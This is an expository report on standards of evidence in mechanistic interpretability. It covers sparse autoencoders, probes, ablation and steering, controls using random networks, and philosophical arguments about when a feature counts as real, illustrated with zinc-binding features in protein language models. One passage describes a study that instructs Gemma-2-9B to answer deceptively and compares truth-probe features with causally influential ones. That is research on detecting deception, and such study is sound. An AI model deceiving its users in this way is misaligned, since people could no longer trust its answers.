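# When a learned feature counts as real: standards of evidence for interpretability claims in science

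## What a learned feature is and what calling it real could mean

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training on data sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights; no programmer chooses them. The people who build a network can therefore measure how well it predicts without knowing how. Scientists have a further reason to look inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that a network that outperforms human-designed tools in some field, such as protein folding, probably represents something about the world that scientists in that field do not yet know.

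Researchers who look inside such networks mostly report features, which are internal patterns that they take to represent something, such as a binding site or a family of related proteins. They disagree about when a reported feature should be called real, partly because "real" can mean several different things.

### Activations as vectors, features as directions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. A protein language model learns from these chains much as a text model learns from sentences. Most of the protein work described here uses the ESM-2 family of models. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM-2's training hides about 15% of the residues and the network learns to predict them from the rest. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each residue, called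 the residue's activation. In the version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, this list has 320 entries.

A list of 320 numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space of 320 dimensions. Three dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose the activation at one residue is (1.2, 1.6, −1), and suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "this residue binds zinc". To read the feature off, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the dot product:

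1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0

At another residue the activation is (1.2, −0.9, 4), and the same sum is 0.72 − 0.72 + 0 = 0. The feature is active at the first residue and inactive at the second, but the first entry of the activation is 1.2 at both, so that entry alone can't distinguish them.

This is why researchers look for directions and not just for single entries (the "neurons"). Early studies tried to interpret neurons one by one and found, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found at most 46 neurons per layer of the small ESM-2 protein model that clearly matched a known biological concept, covering 15 concepts. Among directions,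 they found up to 2,548 per layer, covering 143 concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder

Simon and Zou got their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In symbols, for an activation $x$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are the dictionary directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$, which is zero for nearly all features. With $b = 0$, the toy activation above, (1.2, 1.6, −1), is 2 times the zinc direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus 1 times the direction (0, 0, −1). A dictionary might hold thousands of other directions, all with strength zero at this residue.

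Training minimises two things at once. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, use the common form

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten activation. The first term penalises errors in the rewriting, the second penalises using many features or strong ones, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. (They also rescale every direction to length one after each training step, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the strengths, lengthen the directions to compensate, and escape the penalty without becoming sparse at all.) Other designs fix the number of active features outright. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE on a protein model with 6 billion parameters that has 16,384 features and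 allows exactly 64 of them at each residue. A group of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for every one of the 16,384, and sorted 2,984 of them under binding sites for other molecules.

Neither term of the objective measures what the protein model does with the activation afterwards. An SAE can score perfectly on both and still split the activation in a way that the later layers don't use.

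### Reading a property and intervening on it

An SAE learns directions from the activations, and the researcher then has to work out what each one stands for. A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen, such as zinc binding. It is a small classifier trained to predict that property from the activations, and if it succeeds on proteins it has not seen, the property is decodable. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when it produced a large catalogue of information present in the activations of language models. They add that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still requires care.

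Probes only read. Three other methods change something inside the model and watch the result:

- Ablation removes a component or a feature, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes in the output.
- Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and measures what changes.
- Steering pushes the activations along a feature's direction while the model runs, to see whether the output moves towards the property. (With an SAE, a researcher can also clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value.)

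### A direction for zinc

The running example in this report is a protein model in which a single direction is active at zinc-binding sites and almost nowhere else. Many proteins hold a zinc ion with a few residues positioned around it. In the most common textbook case, the zinc finger, two cysteines and two histidines bind the ion, which stabilises a small fold. Both amino acids also occur in many places with no zinc nearby, so a direction that picks out the zinc-binding ones has to reflect more than the identity of the residue.

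The example is a simplified version of real findings. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini compared the features of their SAE on the small ESM-2 model with annotations from the protein database UniProt, measuring each match by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the residues where the feature is active that carry the annotation. Recall is the share of the annotated residues where the feature is active. They used a lenient rule, accepting a match when either figure passed 0.8, and found 395 matches, including several features that are active at zinc fingers. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) work with a different SAE on the same model. The best zinc-finger feature in that SAE has an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low when either is low) of 0.907, out of a maximum of 1.

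So, does the model have a feature for zinc binding?

### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "the model has a feature for X" can mean that X is decodable, so that someone with access only to the activations could say where X occurs. An F1 of 0.907 is good evidence of that. Comparison with an untrained system strengthens such evidence, because some properties can be read from almost anything computed from the input. When Simon and Zou scrambled the weights of ESM-2 and trained an SAE on the result, no feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that folds proteins, makes this comparison part of its labelling. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. In one of the paper's models, 13.7% of features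 get a label by this rule, against 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

Calling a feature real can also mean that it is stable. For example, a zinc direction might appear again when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, or when another SAE is trained on a different protein model. Stability can't be assumed. Hinjos and Urcelay list variation in the learned dictionary between random starts among the known faults of SAEs. The stronger claim, that different models share the same features, is called universality. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical test of SAE features in a language model, describes universality as a widespread assumption in the field.

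A third meaning is that the model uses the feature, so changing the zinc direction changes the model's later computation in the way the claim predicts. Removing the direction should make the model worse at filling in the cysteines and histidines around a zinc ion but leave its predictions elsewhere mostly unchanged.

Or the speaker may mean that the feature is the model's own unit of computation. Suppose a model uses one direction for cysteines that bind zinc and another for histidines that bind zinc. An SAE with a small dictionary might merge them into a single zinc direction. Pushing along the merged direction would still change the output, but "zinc" would be the researcher's summary of two things the model handles separately. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving a network "at its joints", but researchers disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide a network.

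Finally, the sentence can mean that the feature corresponds to something in nature. For zinc this is hardly in doubt, because chemists knew about zinc-binding sites long before anyone trained a protein model. The question matters much more for a feature that matches no known annotation, which could reflect a new kind of site or a quirk of the database. Showing that the model uses a feature does not settle this. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a feature that tells a biologist nothing about fish.

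### The use criterion

Under the use criterion, a feature counts as real only when an intervention shows that the model uses it. Of the five claims, the criterion concerns only the claim of use. A feature that meets it is real as a working part of the model, but it may belong to just one of several equally good ways of dividing up the same computation, and it may respond to an accidental pattern in the training data.

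The word "only" in the criterion makes the model's use of a feature a necessary condition, so a decodable feature that reappears in every training run does not count if nobody has shown that the model uses it. The word "shows" makes the criterion a standard of evidence. Since the model may well use a feature that no one has tested, the criterion is best read as a rule about when researchers should report a feature as real, rather than about when the feature begins to exist.

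Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning for this in *Position*, their case for causal standards in interpretability. They use a ladder of three questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: does A go along with B, does changing A change B, and would changing A have changed B in this particular case? Evidence on one question is not enough to support a claim about the next. The use criterion requires evidence on the second. Their example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that anyone has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

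The zinc features show how much the details of that evidence can matter. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini started from random amino-acid sequences, raised the strength of chosen features, and let ESM-2 rewrite each sequence over 100 rounds. In 180 sequences, one for each combination of settings, an annotation tool found 24 zinc-finger matches when they raised the two best zinc features together and 3 when they raised the best one alone. It found none when they raised random features or left the model unaltered. This is some evidence that the model uses the zinc features, though the matching regions averaged only 31% similarity to known zinc fingers.

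Hinjos and Urcelay followed much the same procedure with an SAE that Simon and Zou had released, but set a stricter test of success. They clamped the feature with the F1 of 0.907 at eight strengths, with 100 sequences for each, and got no complete zinc-finger motifs. By a looser measure, the share of sequences with any resemblance to the zinc-finger family rose from 67% without clamping to 99% at the best strengths, in runs where a second network pulled the edited activations back towards typical ones. They trace the higher scores in those runs to extra histidine, not to completed motifs, and extra histidine is not what a claim about zinc fingers predicts. But the failure may lie with the clamp, which can change which amino acids appear but cannot arrange them relative to one another, so the result does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

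### Why no definition of "feature" has settled

In early work on image recognition, a feature was more or less what a neuron responded to, such as red or a vertical edge. Once neurons turned out to respond to several things each, researchers began to define features as directions instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the definition now in common use, that features are directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. This leaves open who has to find the concept interpretable, and a network trained on proteins may well track something for which biologists have no word. Some researchers therefore define features without reference to people, as the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. That is probably closer to what most of them are looking for, but it is very hard to check outside small networks trained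 on simple tasks.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a thing inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for the property of the input that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the zinc example, the vehicle is a list of 320 numbers and the content is a fact of chemistry, so someone who asks whether "the zinc feature" is real could be asking about either.

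The remaining definitions differ in how much they require of a feature. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is any subspace of the activations (a direction, or a plane or larger space that several directions span), and showing whether it means anything takes further evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* requires much more of an interpretable feature. It must respond reliably to a human concept in the input, and manipulating it must change the same concept in the output. This makes the use criterion true almost by stipulation, because a direction that fails the manipulation test does not count as an interpretable feature. The geometric definition from Joshi and colleagues leaves the criterion open to dispute, so defenders of the criterion have to explain why use should matter more than the other four claims.

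## Why finding a feature does not show that the model uses it

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example of a feature that can be decoded but that the model does not use. A layer's activation consists of two numbers, which are equal on every input, and the model's output is the second number. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly. The slope it learns is 1, which suggests that adding 1 to the first number would add 1 to the output, but the output would not change. The probe works because the two numbers are always equal on natural inputs, whereas an intervention on the first number leaves the second unchanged.

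A probe that reads the second number, or the average of the two, scores just as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a general problem: many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so the accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, or whether it uses any of them. The missing evidence is that

$$p(y \mid do(h_c := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

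where $y$ is the output, $h_c$ is the part of the activation that lies along the candidate direction, and $do$ means that the researcher sets this part to a new value $\tilde{h}$ instead of waiting for an input that produces it. In words, the outputs change when the researcher changes that part of the activation.

### Why activations hold information that nothing uses

ESM-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to the activation it received instead of replacing it. The identity of an amino acid, which enters at the first layer, therefore tends to remain in the activation until some layer cancels it. Training pushes a layer to do that only if the leftover information makes the predictions worse. The activation also has plenty of room for leftover information. A later layer responds to the activation through dot products with its own weights,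 so a change along a direction nearly perpendicular to those weights hardly affects that layer, even if a probe can read a lot of information there.

A probe can also construct a property that the model never computes. By analogy, a running computer game keeps the position, health and equipment of every character in memory because the code needs them to work out the next frame. A simple classifier trained on copies of that memory could probably combine these values to predict quite well which side will win, even though the game's code never computes such a forecast.

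A zinc probe could succeed in the same way. To fill in hidden residues, a protein model has to represent which amino acids are nearby. If the activation at a cysteine carries information about the neighbouring cysteines and histidines, a probe may be able to combine these into "binds zinc" even if the model never combines them that way.

Some properties can be decoded from almost any direction in a model's activations. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests how well probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, can tell 250 navigation problems from 250 logic problems using the activation at the end of the prompt. Probes along random directions averaged 82.5% accuracy, because the two kinds of problem differ so much in their wording. The direction with the strongest effect under intervention reached only 54.0%, barely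 better than guessing. Selecting directions by how well they separated the two tasks would therefore have excluded the one with the strongest effect.

### Controls on the probe

Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. The probe may detect something correlated with the property, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech. The model's later layers may not use the property. Or the probe may be powerful enough to fit noise, so that it can succeed even when the activations don't contain the property.

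Researchers first worked on the problem of overly powerful probes. Testing a probe on new sentences only partly detects memorisation, because the same words recur. A probe that has memorised "table" as a noun will usually label it correctly in a new sentence. To check for memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label, the same in every context, and trained the probe to predict those labels (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). A probe can predict these arbitrary labels well only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

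The control tasks soon drew objections. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal model for a control task therefore just memorises labels, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a linguistic one. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This penalises a probe that reaches high accuracy only with great effort. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts the property by prompting the language model itself. Its method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By the selectivity measure it was the worst probe in the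 comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

All of this work is about whether a probe's success is due to the activations or to the probe itself. Even a perfectly selective probe could still be reading the first of Guo and colleagues' two numbers.

### Taking the information out

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced a more direct test, amnesic probing. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it, they used a linear probe to locate the direction of a property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much worse the model became at its task. The removal is easy. For example, taking the zinc direction out of the earlier toy activation, (1.2, 1.6, −1), leaves (0, 0, −1).

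Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model needs the property. They add that other work has set two conditions for removing a property. The removal should take out all of the property and leave unrelated information alone.

Studies of single neurons in image networks had already found similar results. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neuron's selectivity for one class of image is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Selectivity here means responding strongly to one class and weakly to the rest, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of neurons in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. The neurons that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those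 whose removal damaged performance. Selectivity combined with a neuron's average activity predicted the damage better, which makes sense because setting a neuron to zero changes little if its activity is already near zero.

Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SAE features. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe in the model for whether a statement is true. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly small changes in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed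 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Part of that difference was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the shared features for their influence on the answer. The difference also shrank, to 12.2% versus 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The small overlap between the rankings is stronger evidence than this difference.

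A model can also use a feature that probes fail to find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, which it learned to do without error. The model divides each image into patches and keeps an activation for each patch, plus one for an extra position, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed only in whether one object was present, such as an image with objects A and B and another with only A. They copied activations between the model's runs on the two images, and separately trained probes to predict the total count from each kind of position.

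| Position | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with objects | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patches with objects | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Middle | Yes, around 90% | No |
| CLS token | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the activation at object A from the two-object image into the one-object image, and the model answered 2. This is surprising because A is in the same place in both images, so copying its activation should change nothing. The activation evidently carried information about the rest of the image that later layers used and a linear probe could hardly detect. That information wasn't a precise count, since with three or four objects the same kind of patching moved the answer towards the right number but mostly fell short of it.

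The description of the CLS token as "not used" needs qualification. Huang and Chang suspect, in what they call a preliminary explanation, that information from other positions is still being added to the token in the middle layers, so anything patched in there changes again before the end. They found the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but all in one small model trained on an artificial task.

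### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights cannot have learned to use any feature. If a method finds convincing features in such a network, then finding similar features in a trained network is only weak evidence that the trained network uses them.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare trained Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights they had randomised in several ways. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote a description of what activates the feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words activate it. The scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and random versions of the largest model, though the trained versions had a clearer lead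 in the smallest models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words, and random weights preserve this sparsity. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ where most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change but $z$ stays the same, so an SAE can recover it. Real networks are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random non-linear networks can also preserve the sparse structure, and perhaps strengthen it.

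The trained and untrained models have different kinds of features. In the untrained Pythia, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a difference that the description scores do not capture. Simon and Zou's scrambled protein model likewise had features only for types of amino acid. A zinc feature would therefore pass this control. Passing shows that the feature depends on what the model learned, which an F1 score alone cannot show, but a trained model may also contain by-products of learning that its later computations do not use.

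In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. During training, they either froze some of its parts at random values or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test that used a few features as a probe.

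They did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing features changes one fact about an entity without disturbing others. Tests that intervene on the model can therefore also fail to tell good features from bad ones. However, the limited-distance version is less random than it sounds, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

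To test whether SAEs recover known features, the same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all from the most common, but still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design recovered 43% of the directions.

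The widest collection of such results is in Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a study from 2009 in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues list the interpretability methods that have given plausible results on random networks:

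- Feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their importance for the output.
- Probing.
- Sparse autoencoders.
- Circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when researchers ablate the rest.
- Causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network and tests the match by intervening on them.

Circuit discovery and causal abstraction both rely on interventions, so their presence on the list matters for the use criterion. Their inclusion is based on earlier work. An exhaustive study of toy networks found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks, and Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations for random networks.

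The paper's new experiments cover only correlations and probes. In one, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 20 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those for the random copies.

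The statistics behind the film-review result are strict. With 20 random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{20 + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained model. The lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a single random copy matches the trained model, the value rises to 0.095 and misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A layer can therefore fail this test and still be better than nearly all of the random copies. In the film-review experiment the trained model's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

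### What natural inputs leave open

Results from random networks show that some popular scores are weak evidence. Guo and colleagues also prove that, without strong assumptions about the model, no score computed only from natural activations and outputs can in general determine what an intervention will do.

The idea fits in a few lines. Suppose that on every natural input the third entry of the activation is −1, and compare two possible models:

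$$F(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad G(x) = x_1 + 5\,(x_3 + 1)$$

On natural inputs the bracket is zero, so the two models give identical outputs, and every correlation, probe or ranking is the same for both. Adding 1 to the third entry leaves the output of $F$ unchanged but raises the output of $G$ by 5. Replacing the 5 with another number could make the output of $G$ rise or fall by any amount. This concern applies to the data in their experiments, because within each small group of similar prompts that they analysed, nearly all of a typical steering edit pointed in directions along which the activations had not varied.

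Researchers who have the model's weights can do better by computing the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients and probes in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

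Predictions of no change were counted as wrong, so the low score does not quite mean that the predictions were worse than a coin toss. In three of the four models, about a third of the features got a prediction of no change or very close to it, mostly because the feature was never active at the last position in the prompt, the only one the probe read.

Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

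### How much a successful probe is worth

Decodability is still some evidence of use. Tiwari and colleagues' probe-only features changed six times as many answers as random ones in the main test. Hayne and colleagues suggest that probes work as well as they do because the neurons they find partly overlap with the ones the model uses. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found a direction with a probe and then confirmed it by intervention. Other attempts at such confirmation have failed. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, a probe recognised false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but an intervention based on it did not reach the mechanism behind the model's false statements.

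How much evidence a probe gives depends on how often it would succeed anyway. Take some invented numbers for the zinc direction. Before any test, a researcher puts the probability that the model uses it at 0.30. If the model does use it, a probe will succeed with probability 0.95. If the model doesn't, the probe will still succeed with probability 0.80, because so much about the nearby amino acids is there to read. After a success, Bayes' rule gives

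$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.285}{0.845} \approx 0.34$$

The probability has gone from 0.30 to 0.34. The success counts in favour of use, but hardly enough to change anyone's mind.

A harder test would give stronger evidence. Suppose the probe also has to beat the same probe on untrained networks, and that it would do so with probability 0.90 if the model uses the direction and 0.40 if it doesn't. A success would then raise the probability that the model uses the direction from 0.30 to 0.49. Nearly all of the improvement over the easier test comes from lowering the chance that the probe succeeds when the model doesn't use the direction. Researchers can read evolutionary distances from the DNA model Evo 2, and the dispute over whether the model uses them is largely about how high that chance is.

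With the original numbers, a failed probe would be more informative than a successful one, because it would lower the probability that the model uses the feature from 0.30 to about 0.10. This assumes that a probe misses a used feature only 5% of the time. In the middle layers that Huang and Chang studied, patching changed the answer but probes found little, which suggests that the true rate for linear probes could be much higher.

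## The argument that use makes a feature real, and the rival criteria

Probes and feature scores are weak evidence that a model uses a feature. This is a good reason to run interventions, but it doesn't explain why use should decide whether a feature counts as real, when stability or a match with something in nature might decide it instead. The case for giving use this role comes mostly from the philosophy of science. Put together from several philosophers' work, it has five premises:

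1. When researchers report a feature, they mean to help explain how the model produces its outputs.
2. Something inside the model helps explain its outputs only if it is one of their causes.
3. One thing causes another only if some possible intervention on the first would change the second.
4. A proposed feature that causes nothing in the model's later computation is not a real feature of the model.
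5. Researchers can show what an intervention would do only by carrying it out.

Therefore a feature counts as real only when an intervention shows that the model uses it.

### Features as explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles. Researchers can't see features directly, but posit them to explain the network behaviour they can see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as a search for causal explanations made up of things that really exist in the model, rather than convenient fictions. Anyone who accepts this definition must also accept premise 1.

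But some people who report features have other aims. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation" and find three levels. At the lowest level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must use it. Baker and colleagues decline to call any level more correct than the others, because each suits different research. For example, an engineer who wants a paralysed patient to control a robotic arm may look for brain activity that tracks an intended movement without driving any muscle. Similarly, a biologist can train a detector of zinc-binding sites on a protein model's activations without caring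 whether the model uses that information.

Premise 1 therefore limits the argument to features that researchers report as explanations of the model.

Premise 2 is harder to reject. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, give an example of how prediction can be a poor substitute for causal evidence. They used two kinds of regression to predict activity in one person's fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, from a layer of the image classifier AlexNet. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each regression, they then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. A researcher who had explained the region's role by the most predictive units would have had two very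 different explanations and no way to choose between them.

Some explanations refer to purposes instead of causes. For example, one could say that the model represents zinc because this helps it fill in hidden residues. That explanation is true only if the representation does help, so it also depends on a causal claim.

### What counts as a cause

Premise 3 comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he argues that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while other relevant variables are held fixed. An intervention sets X and overrides whatever normally determines it. It must affect Y only through X, and it must be independent of other causes of Y. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't produce one, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

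This definition is demanding. Pushing a model's activations along the zinc direction counts as an intervention on that direction only if any change in the output comes through that direction, not through something else the push disturbs.

The definition also requires only that an intervention be possible in principle. The moon causes tides even though nobody can move it, and a model can likewise use a feature that nobody has tested.

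### To be real is to have causal powers

Premise 4 comes from Samuel Alexander's objection, in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), to the view that minds exist but do nothing. He thought that something that does nothing would be kept only for show and eventually abolished. Jaegwon Kim later gave the name "Alexander's dictum" to the underlying principle that to be real is to have causal powers.

Alexander's prediction doesn't hold for neural networks, which can keep information that nothing in them uses. Premise 4 also doesn't follow from the dictum, because an unused zinc direction does have causal powers. It causes a probe to give the right answer, and it would affect any new layer trained to read it. It lacks effects only on the model's own later computation, and the dictum gives no reason to give those effects more weight than effects on a probe.

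Premise 1 can fill the gap. Effects inside the model matter more because researchers wanted to explain the model. But then premise 4 is true only in a restricted form: a direction with no effects inside the model is not a real part of how the model works. It may still be a real pattern in the activations.

Kim used the dictum to raise a problem about the mind. If neurons cause everything we do, beliefs and desires seem to have nothing left to cause. A similar worry applies to features, since every output follows from individual activations and weights. The worry is less serious for directions. The strength of the zinc direction is a weighted sum of entries in the activation, so changing it requires changing some of those entries. On Woodward's account, both the direction and the entries can be causes, provided intervening on each would change the output.

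### Hacking's electrons

Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) contains the best-known argument for believing in things one can manipulate. A friend had told him about an experiment that searched for quarks, which carry a fraction of an electron's charge, by looking for fractional charges on a small niobium ball. The experimenters adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and Hacking concluded about these particles that "if you can spray them then they are real."

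Hacking's full argument is more careful than this. Experimenting on something does not commit anyone to its existence, since the experiment might show that it isn't there. He argues that physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because they build devices that use the behavior of electrons to study other things. Steering a model along its zinc direction to see whether zinc fingers appear is only an experiment on the proposed feature. A laboratory that routinely used the direction to design zinc-binding proteins, or to work out what a later layer does, would be a closer parallel to the physicists' use of electrons.

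Hacking's argument also treats use as sufficient for believing that something is real, whereas the use criterion requires use to be necessary. Hacking did express doubts about astronomical objects that nobody can manipulate, in a 1989 paper on gravitational lenses. But astronomers have since gathered very strong evidence for black holes without manipulating any.

Premise 5 is too strong for another reason. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts that were shaped and moved like worms just as they hunted worms. This suggests that the frogs' hunting uses only features that the cutouts and worms share, even though nobody intervened on the frogs' brains. For a neural network, researchers can sometimes calculate an intervention's effect from the weights. If the later weights all map a direction to zero, researchers can tell without running the model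 that changing the direction would do nothing. Gradients can also approximate these effects, as Guo and colleagues found when they used them to predict the effects of ablation.

Premise 5 can reasonably require only evidence about what an intervention would do. Running the intervention is usually the most direct way to get that evidence.

### Accounts of representation that require use

Philosophers and neuroscientists have arrived at similar requirements by asking when an internal state represents something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not any system uses it. A representation in the stronger sense also needs later operations that are sensitive to what the state is about.

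Jacqueline Harding turned this idea into conditions for language models. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system performing a task and divides it into the layers before some activation and the layers after it. The activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
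- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

The third condition exists because researchers want to explain errors as well as successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model trained to judge grammar rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a state inside the model can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, a researcher tests for this by patching in information from another input and checking whether the model then makes the predicted mistake.

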